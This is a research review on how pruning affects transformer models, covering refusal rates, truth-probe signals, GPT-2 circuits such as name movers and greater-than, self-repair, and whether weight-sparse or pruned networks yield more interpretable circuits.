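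The results also do not clearly show an "unsafe ticket". The 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, but its processing of the requests hardly changed. Pruning may have made the model more willing to refuse in general rather than removing a separate subnetwork that produces harmful text. The choice of weights did matter, because removing 3% uniformly across the model left 11.2% of answers unsafe and cut usefulness to 2.70. But the experiments did not test whether the removed weights could produce harmful answers on their own, a sufficiency test that a circuit has to pass.

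There is less evidence about how refusal is affected when engineers prune a model simply to make it smaller. Si and colleagues found that storing each of Mistral-7B's weights in 8 bits kept its rates of unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals within about two points of the original's, but this method keeps every weight, so the result is weak evidence about pruning. Haider and colleagues warn that removing components could disable refusal by accident. The risk seems real, since ordinary calibration text may contain few requests that a model should refuse, and the usual tests of pruned models would not reveal the loss.

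Pruning can also weaken the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors, and recorded its hidden vectors. For each layer, they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them. If pruning halves the distance between the groups and leaves their spread unchanged, this ratio falls to a quarter.

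The ratio fell as Wanda removed more weights, mildly up to 50% sparsity and severely at 65%. The signal was always strongest around layers 10 to 15. Even at 50%, simple classifiers trained on the pruned model's vectors were worse at telling true statements from false ones than those trained on the original's.

Removing fewer weights from the layers with the strongest signal made the classifiers worse, because it took too many weights from the early layers, on which the later ones depend. Fu and colleagues got better results by using OWL's outlier-based allocation for the first ten layers and protecting the middle layers as before. Together with calibration text based on questions about common misconceptions, this gave 88% accuracy at 50% sparsity.

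Fu and colleagues describe this as preserving the ability to detect lies, but the classifiers show only that the hidden vectors contain information about truth. The model may not use that information when it answers. Testing this would require ablating the signal and checking whether the model's answers become less truthful.

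## What pruning does to attention heads and MLP neurons in known circuits

When researchers already know which parts of a model form the circuit for a task, they can check ordinary pruning more closely by seeing what it does to those parts. Earlier studies relied almost entirely on overall scores, and two from 2019 suggested that attention heads were largely expendable.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Only eight of the 96 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, changed the score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.15. The last heads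 to be pruned had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that heads are redundant, but this redundancy has limits. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together without retraining, quality fell sharply after they had removed 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's. Voita and colleagues could remove far more because they kept training the encoder as they pruned it, and some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too.

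### Two ways to measure a head's contribution

Direct logit attribution splits the model's final scores among its components. This is possible because the final residual stream is a sum of their outputs. For the Mary-and-John task, a component's direct contribution to the right name's lead is:

```
contribution  =  (u_Mary − u_John) · c / s
```

Here c is the component's output at the last word of the prompt, u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that turn the final stream into each name's logit, and s is the number that the last normalisation step divides the stream by. Suppose u_Mary − u_John is (1, −1) and s is 1. A head that outputs (3, 1) adds 2 to Mary's lead, and one that outputs (0, 1) subtracts 1 from it.

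This method misses heads that work through other heads, but activation patching includes them. Researchers run the model on a corrupted sentence, in which another name replaces the second "John", and save one head's output. They then run the original sentence, substitute the saved output for that head, and recompute every later layer. The change in Mary's lead is the head's total effect. In GPT-2 small, the heads that detect the repeated name contribute almost nothing directly, but the name movers, which copy a name to the output, depend on their signal.

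### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (October 2026) used both methods on pruned versions of GPT-2 small. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random, and did not retrain the model. They measured a head's magnitude by the size of its query weights and a neuron's by the size of its incoming weights.

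For each model, the table gives the share of sentences in which the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one, the right name's average lead in logits, and the perplexity on a set of simple children's stories.

| Removed | Sparsity | Right name preferred | Average lead | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| Heads, by magnitude | 30% | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 |
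| | 50% | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| | 70% | 47.9% | −0.11 | 83.8 |
| Heads, at random | 30% | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| | 50% | 31.0% | −0.59 | 140.7 |
| | 70% | 41.6% | −0.24 | 538.4 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 30% | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| | 50% | 33.7% | −1.32 | 262.3 |
| | 70% | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |
| Neurons, at random | 30% | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| | 50% | 38.2% | −0.50 | 300.5 |
| | 70% | 47.9% | −0.04 | 1,126 |

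Guessing between the two names would be right about 50% of the time, so none of the pruned models could still do the task. Some could no longer tell the names apart, and others consistently preferred the wrong one.

Pruning the same percentage of attention heads and MLP neurons can remove different numbers of weights. In GPT-2 small, the MLP neurons together hold twice as many weights as the heads, so removing 30% of the neurons deletes about 17 million weights, while removing 30% of the heads deletes 8.5 million.

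### Heads that disappear

Pruning 30% of the heads by magnitude removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads, whereas random pruning would have removed about eight. At 50%, pruning had removed all the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers, so they contributed nothing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this failure "zeroing".

They attribute the remaining 45.7% accuracy to computation outside the circuit, which they think happens to favour the right name. That explanation is unnecessary, since a model with no information about the answer would do about as well. Their view that this is the less dangerous failure is better supported, because anyone who lists the removed heads can see that the circuit is gone, and the model's errors have no consistent direction.

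### Heads that copy the wrong name

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name in more than four out of five sentences. Its average lead of −2.48 means that "John" was about 12 times as probable as "Mary". The two strongest name movers still copied names, but they attended mostly to the wrong one, giving "John" 60% and 65% of their attention and "Mary" only 12% and 5%.

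Direct logit attribution shows where the wrong answer came from. The figures are rounded, and the row for other components is the total minus the four classes.

| Component | Contribution in GPT-2 | After removing 30% of neurons by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.58 | −1.10 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | 0.48 |
| Backup name movers | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.38 | 0.08 |
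| All other components | 0.65 | −1.43 |
| Total lead | 2.94 | −2.48 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this "inversion" of the circuit. The name movers did change sign, but more than half of the preference for the wrong name came from components outside these four classes.

The negative name movers probably still worked as usual. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. If the name movers in the pruned model promote "John", such heads should lower the score of "John", which helps "Mary". A contribution of 0.48 favours the right name, although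 Faumi and Sumanathilaka count the change of sign as further harm.

The name movers may have switched because pruning damaged the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which normally turns their attention away from "John". When Wang and colleagues disrupted that signal in the unpruned model, attention to "John" rose, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka found damage to the same connection in all twelve pruned models. Without the signal, a name mover may copy whichever name draws the most attention, and "John" appears twice. This would also explain why removing heads at random produced a milder preference for the wrong name, since some name movers survived but had lost some of the heads that guide them.

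Faumi and Sumanathilaka also blame damage to the information that the heads receive, but their explanation of that damage contradicts their method. They describe removing the neurons with the lowest scores, yet they attribute the result to magnitude pruning removing the largest neurons, which they say encode names and positions. Either this explanation is wrong, or the code removed the largest neurons and the experiment did not test ordinary magnitude pruning.

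Removing the lowest-scoring neurons could still do severe damage, because the score doesn't account for a neuron's outgoing weights or how active it is. The magnitude method also ranked neurons across the whole model, while the random method removed the same share from every layer, so magnitude pruning may have removed nearly all the neurons in a few layers.

There is some evidence that magnitude pruning disrupted an early layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the pruned models with a separate network trained to reconstruct GPT-2's hidden vectors. At layer 1, this network's error was over 350 times the usual level after magnitude pruning of 30% of the neurons, but only about 1.6 times after random pruning. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 could still do the task after losing any one MLP except the first. Shuffling the mask within each layer would test whether the choice of individual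 neurons mattered.

The pruned models also weren't corrected for the average output of the removed neurons. Adding that average back as a constant, as FLAP does, would show whether the name mover heads lacked information about the sentence or only an input that is the same for every sentence.

The score for heads is crude too. Like the neurons that Asiaee rescaled, heads that behave identically can have very different scores, because smaller key weights can offset larger query weights.

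### Whether ordinary tests miss the damage

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that output measures and structural checks can both miss this kind of damage, but their evidence is weak. The damage to the reversed model is clear from its task accuracy, which at 17.7% was the lowest of the twelve and far below guessing. Checking that the heads were still present could not have revealed the damage, because pruning neurons does not remove any heads.

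Judged by perplexity, the reversed model was less damaged than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random (74.6 against 140.1). But 74.6 was still more than six times the starting value of 11.5, so the reversed model was clearly damaged by this measure too.

A better comparison is with the model that had 70% of its heads pruned by magnitude. This removed about 20 million weights, compared with 17 million for the reversed model, and gave a perplexity of 83.8. The two models look similar in size and perplexity, but one guesses between the names and the other systematically picks the wrong one. This supports the narrower claim that perplexity is a poor guide to how a particular ability has failed. Similarly, the pruned Mistral models kept most of their multiple-choice scores but could no longer write useful text.

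To show hidden damage, researchers would need a pruned model with nearly normal perplexity and task accuracy but an altered circuit. Even the least damaged model in this study had twice the original perplexity and scored at chance on the naming task.

The random results also come from a single seed, so each reflects one draw of heads or neurons. Removing 50% of the heads at random gave almost the same perplexity as removing 30%, which suggests that a few unlucky removals may have caused most of the harm. GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters, and larger models may have more spare capacity. Retraining might repair either kind of failure.

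### Comparing years

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment on a task that relies more on MLPs. The task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which gave the GPT-2 small model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 32. On average, it gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

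Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit. Several attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do most of the comparing. When they gave every path outside the circuit information from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, the circuit kept 89.5% of the probability difference. When they gave that information only to the circuit, the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

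Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores to the possible end years, and the start year changes only the strength of that pattern. The right cutoff moves with the start year, so making the comparison takes several neurons. The ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in the layer-10 MLP together produced a rough version of it.

The circuit is also less general than "greater-than" suggests. When a sentence gave the year something ended and left GPT-2 to predict the year it started, GPT-2 still predicted a start later than the end, using the same circuit.

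The unpruned model got 94.0% of these sentences right in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's version of the test. Pruning reduced its accuracy as follows:

| Removed | 30% sparsity | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Heads, at random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At equal percentages, removing neurons did more harm than removing heads, which fits a task that depends on MLPs. The pattern is less clear when measured by the number of weights removed. Removing 30% of the neurons at random deleted more weights than removing 50% of the heads at random, yet left accuracy much higher. The causal experiments by Hanna and colleagues are better evidence than these pruning results that MLPs do the comparing.

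The near-zero scores, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe as another inversion, may instead come from the model copying the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit's heads raise the start year's score above every other token's, and that later MLPs then favour the years after it. A model that lost the MLPs' contribution but kept the heads' could answer "32" every time, which is always wrong, without having reversed the order of the years. Counting how often the pruned models repeated the start year would test this.

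The head-level results for this task are harder to trust. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat six heads as the circuit, but only head 1 in layer 9 is in the main circuit that Hanna and colleagues describe. They label head 7 in layer 10 a "comparison" head, but McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses repeated words, so it might help here only by lowering the score of the copied start year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also report identical path-patching results for random neuron pruning at 30% and 50% sparsity, which looks like a copying error.

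### Backup heads and self-repair

The remaining components of a model can also mask the loss of one by compensating for it, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause, is not necessary. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the right answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less.

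Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, using:

```
self-repair  =  (change in the right token's logit)  −  (change in the head's direct contribution)
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

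Part of the repair comes from the last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the same step then enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is:

```
change  =  (S/S′ − 1) · original logit  +  (S/S′) · change in the head's direct contribution
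```

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other head has compensated. Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure. They advise against replacing outputs with zero, which changes the size of the stream the most and is what pruning a head or neuron without any correction does.

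Other components change their output because the output they were offsetting is gone. If an early head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Copy suppression works the same way. When McDougall and colleagues ablated GPT-2's name movers, the two negative heads had less copying to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task.

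The backup heads may have a regular role rather than serving only as spares. Rushing and Nanda note that they also copy names in ordinary text, and suggest that the first suitable head performs the task and signals that it is done. If that head is missing, a later one performs the task instead. They call this explanation speculative, and it would not apply to every head, since the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous word.

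### Surviving, being removed and being important

Self-repair makes it risky to judge a component's importance by whether the model still works without it. Suppose either of two heads can supply the same answer. Removing one does no harm, so testing heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant, but removing both destroys the ability. This could be why Michel and colleagues could remove almost any head alone but only 20% to 40% of them together. GPT-2's later MLPs show the same pattern on the Mary-and-John task.

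A head's survival is also weak evidence that it is important. Pruning can remove one of two equally useful heads and keep the other. A magnitude score can also keep a head that contributes nothing because its weights are large. Survival is stronger evidence in the experiments of Voita and colleagues, who learned which heads to keep by training for translation quality. They held the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the encoder heads' functions. But functions still moved between encoder heads, so the surviving heads are the ones the pruned model needed, not necessarily the ones the original model relied on.

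Removing neurons reversed GPT-2's choice of name, but this does not show that those neurons select the name. They may supply information, or just a constant input, that the attention heads need to select it.

GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2. When one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B was scaled up or down, the next layer's correction changed to match. In such models, a component's direct contribution can be larger than its final effect, because the next layer may remove part of that contribution. Deleting the component would also remove some of that correction.

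## Whether a pruned network is easier to understand

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to trace partly because nearly every part connects to nearly every other. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept often involves many neurons. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a dense network uses too few neurons to approximate a much larger network with few connections. If that is right, a network with most of its weights removed might be easier to understand, and pruning would produce one with little computation.

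The best evidence for this hope comes from models that were sparse while they trained. Pruning a finished model seems to work less well.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. Training was ordinary except that, after each update, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, from all the weights to the target number. They still computed gradients for every weight, so a zeroed weight could return if its next update was large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

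They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They learned a mask over very small nodes, including single neurons and single entries of an attention head's query, key and value vectors, and replaced the value of each node outside the circuit with its average. When sparse and dense models had equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models needed about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) to do the tasks equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

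Some of these circuits are small enough to draw in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the unpruned model does, because the prediction was about that model.

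Single weights also seem easier to explain in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the harm and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules passed for only 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a model from Gao's group and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, but these rates were well above the 1.5% and 0.4% found in two dense models. Individual weights have larger effects in sparse models, which probably makes them easier to describe.

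Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors handle the scattered zeros inefficiently, as they do with unstructured pruning, and the gradient calculation remains dense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

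### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can be easy to read and still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three English tasks, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, and some did on the third, so their advantage does not come only from counting edges.

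But the same search also found circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these nonsense answers right, while the circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. Some nodes also behaved differently once the rest of the model was removed. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

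Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. The two people had different genders in every sentence used to find the circuits, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits found in repeated searches failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

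Part of the problem is that normalisation scales up what remains after nodes are removed, as it does in self-repair, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Drori regards these results as evidence against the search method rather than sparse training, and leaves open whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a stricter search.

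### Pruned vision transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested ordinary pruning with many of these problems in mind. The main model was DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs by treating image patches as tokens. Zhang pruned it with Wanda and then fine-tuned the surviving weights.

To measure whether the weights formed separate modules, Zhang treated each MLP as a web of connections and divided its units into 12 groups. The measure compares how much connection strength crosses between groups in the real network and in shuffled copies:

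```
cut  =  sum over groups of (strength leaving the group / total strength of the group)
gap  =  average cut of shuffled copies  −  cut of the real weights
```

A larger gap means more modular weights. A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to one class, such as American alligators, when every other node is replaced by its average. The table covers models fine-tuned on labelled images, and the circuit results are averaged over 100 classes.

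| | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of the model's remaining weights in a class circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes found in at least 90% of the circuits | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |

The weights became more modular after pruning, but the circuits did not shrink or separate. In four pruned models, two fine-tuned on labels and two by distillation from the dense model, circuits were larger than the dense model's by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 of the 74,160 total nodes. The dense model's circuits had about 11,100 nodes.

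Even the increase in modularity is smaller than it sounds. The cut is a sum over 12 groups, so a gap of 1.03 means the average group sends about nine percentage points less of its connection strength to other groups than it would in a shuffled network. At 70% sparsity, most of the added structure lay in which weights were missing. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights but left the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

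Class circuits look simpler after pruning if you count their weights, but only because the whole network has fewer weights. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, a class circuit uses 228. At 70% sparsity, 300 of those weights remain and a circuit uses about 73, roughly a third as many as in the dense model. At 90%, 100 remain and a circuit uses about 25, roughly a ninth as many.

### Making the comparison fair

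Pruned models usually get extra training, which can change a network even if nothing is removed. Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same fine-tuning. This alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Fine-tuning had a greater effect on single neurons. A score for how well important neurons separated their class fell from 0.853 to 0.773 without any pruning, and was 0.791 in the pruned model. Without the unpruned copy, the loss caused by fine-tuning would have looked like an effect of pruning.

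The circuits also had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. When Zhang trained circuits on the correct labels instead, those from a 90%-sparse model separated their class with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model, so they were solving the task differently from the model.

To deal with normalisation, Zhang limited how much each step could enlarge the remaining signals. Each step in the circuit divides by:

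```
divisor  =  max(divisor in the full model, divisor in the circuit)
```

Suppose the full model divides its signals by 10, and removing nodes lowers the divisor to 4. Without the limit, the remaining signals would be 2.5 times too strong. Zhang found that lifting the limit damaged the dense model's circuits much more than those of the 90%-sparse models. The dense circuits then need more nodes to reach the same fidelity, which makes the sparse models' circuits look smaller by comparison.

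Circuits also have to be equally faithful before their sizes mean much, since a circuit can always shrink by reproducing its model less well. Simple agreement is a poor measure of fidelity when a model rarely predicts a class. If a model recognises alligators in 20 of 100 images, a circuit that never predicts "alligator" agrees with it 80% of the time. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

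```
κ  =  (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

For the useless alligator circuit, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.8, so κ is zero. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached it.

The next table shows how these choices affect the size difference between pruned and dense circuits, in percentage points of nodes. Both pruned models were trained by distillation from the dense model.

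| Comparison | Classes | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 100 | +0.57 | +0.84 |
| Simple agreement instead of κ | 100 | +0.29 | −0.53 |
| Simple agreement, with normalisation limit | 20 | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Simple agreement, without normalisation limit | 20 | −0.18 | −2.32 |

The last two rows come from a coarser comparison on fewer classes, so they are best compared with each other. None of the negative differences is statistically clear, but a less careful study could have taken them as evidence that pruning simplified the model. Other choices have the opposite effect. When the search processed all the images of one class before any others, circuits were 6.1 points larger in the 90%-sparse model than in the dense one, compared with 1.46 points when the images were shuffled.

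The evidence that pruned circuits are no smaller is stronger than the evidence that they are larger. Pruned models are fragile, which could require their circuits to keep extra nodes. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average values, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models kept about half, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. When Zhang instead replaced the nodes left out of a circuit with their values on other images, the pruned circuits were still larger at 70% sparsity but no longer clearly larger at 90%.

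Fragility can also make explanations look better than they are. A common way to test maps that highlight important pixels is to delete those pixels and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster in pruned models, but this was also true when pixels were deleted in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order fell from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

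### Restoring a class's circuit

A circuit's size matters only if the circuit contains what the class depends on. Zhang tested this by pruning DeiT-III to 70% sparsity without fine-tuning, then restoring some of the deleted weights for one class at a time. A weight counted as inside a circuit if it connected two of the circuit's nodes. Zhang measured damage as the drop in the correct class's average log-probability, summed over 100 classes.

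Restoring about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers, all inside a class's own dense circuit, undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or among random nodes, undid at most 42%. For American alligators, the class that Wanda damaged most, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% after the repair.

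The circuit might have helped only because it contained weights with high pruning scores or weights in important layers. Zhang therefore restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside each circuit, matched by layer and score. For Wanda, the weights inside undid 94% of the damage and those outside undid 8%. Weights chosen by the best class-specific score undid 65%. This is strong evidence that the dense circuits contain much of what each class needs. The test did not include the circuits of pruned models, so it is weaker evidence about them.

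Pruning also harms some classes much more than others. At 90% sparsity, classes with larger dense circuits tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 under both Wanda and magnitude pruning. Wanda removed a larger share of the weights in large circuits, but magnitude pruning did not, so heavier pruning of large circuits cannot fully explain the pattern. The link remained after Zhang accounted for factors such as the dense model's confidence and its accuracy on the class. Under magnitude pruning, circuit size also clearly improved on those factors in predicting the damage to new classes, but under Wanda it did not.

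### Training sparse or pruning afterwards

Zhang suggests that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that training has already spread over many units. Wanda and magnitude pruning are also not designed to keep different classes separate, because neither scores weights by class. This explanation seems plausible, but Zhang did not test it by training a sparse vision transformer.

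Sparse training may not be the only way to get small circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with trained dense models and replaced each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs, each with only a few connections.

Suppose a layer adds up four inputs and sends the total to four outputs. A single matrix needs 16 weights to do this. Adding one unit between the inputs and outputs reduces that to eight, with four weights from the inputs and four to the outputs. Pruning the original matrix to eight weights would leave each output connected to only two of the four inputs on average. Pruning only removes connections between existing units, so it cannot create a better set of units.

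Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. It used less than 1% as much training text. Its circuits were similar in size on two tasks and worked better on two others. But the model trained from the start was only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for the sparsest models from Gao's group, so the comparison did not test sparse training at its best.

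The results from Gao and colleagues and Zhang do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of size. Gao's group trained sparse language models on code and tested simple choices between two tokens, while Zhang pruned image classifiers and tested whole object classes. Gao's group counted edges, and by a similar count Zhang's pruned circuits would also look several times simpler. Drori's node counts suggest that sparse training does more than remove edges, but most of those circuits came from searches without a limit on normalisation. A direct comparison would bring the same architecture to equal sparsity by sparse training and by pruning, then count nodes at equal fidelity while controlling for normalisation.
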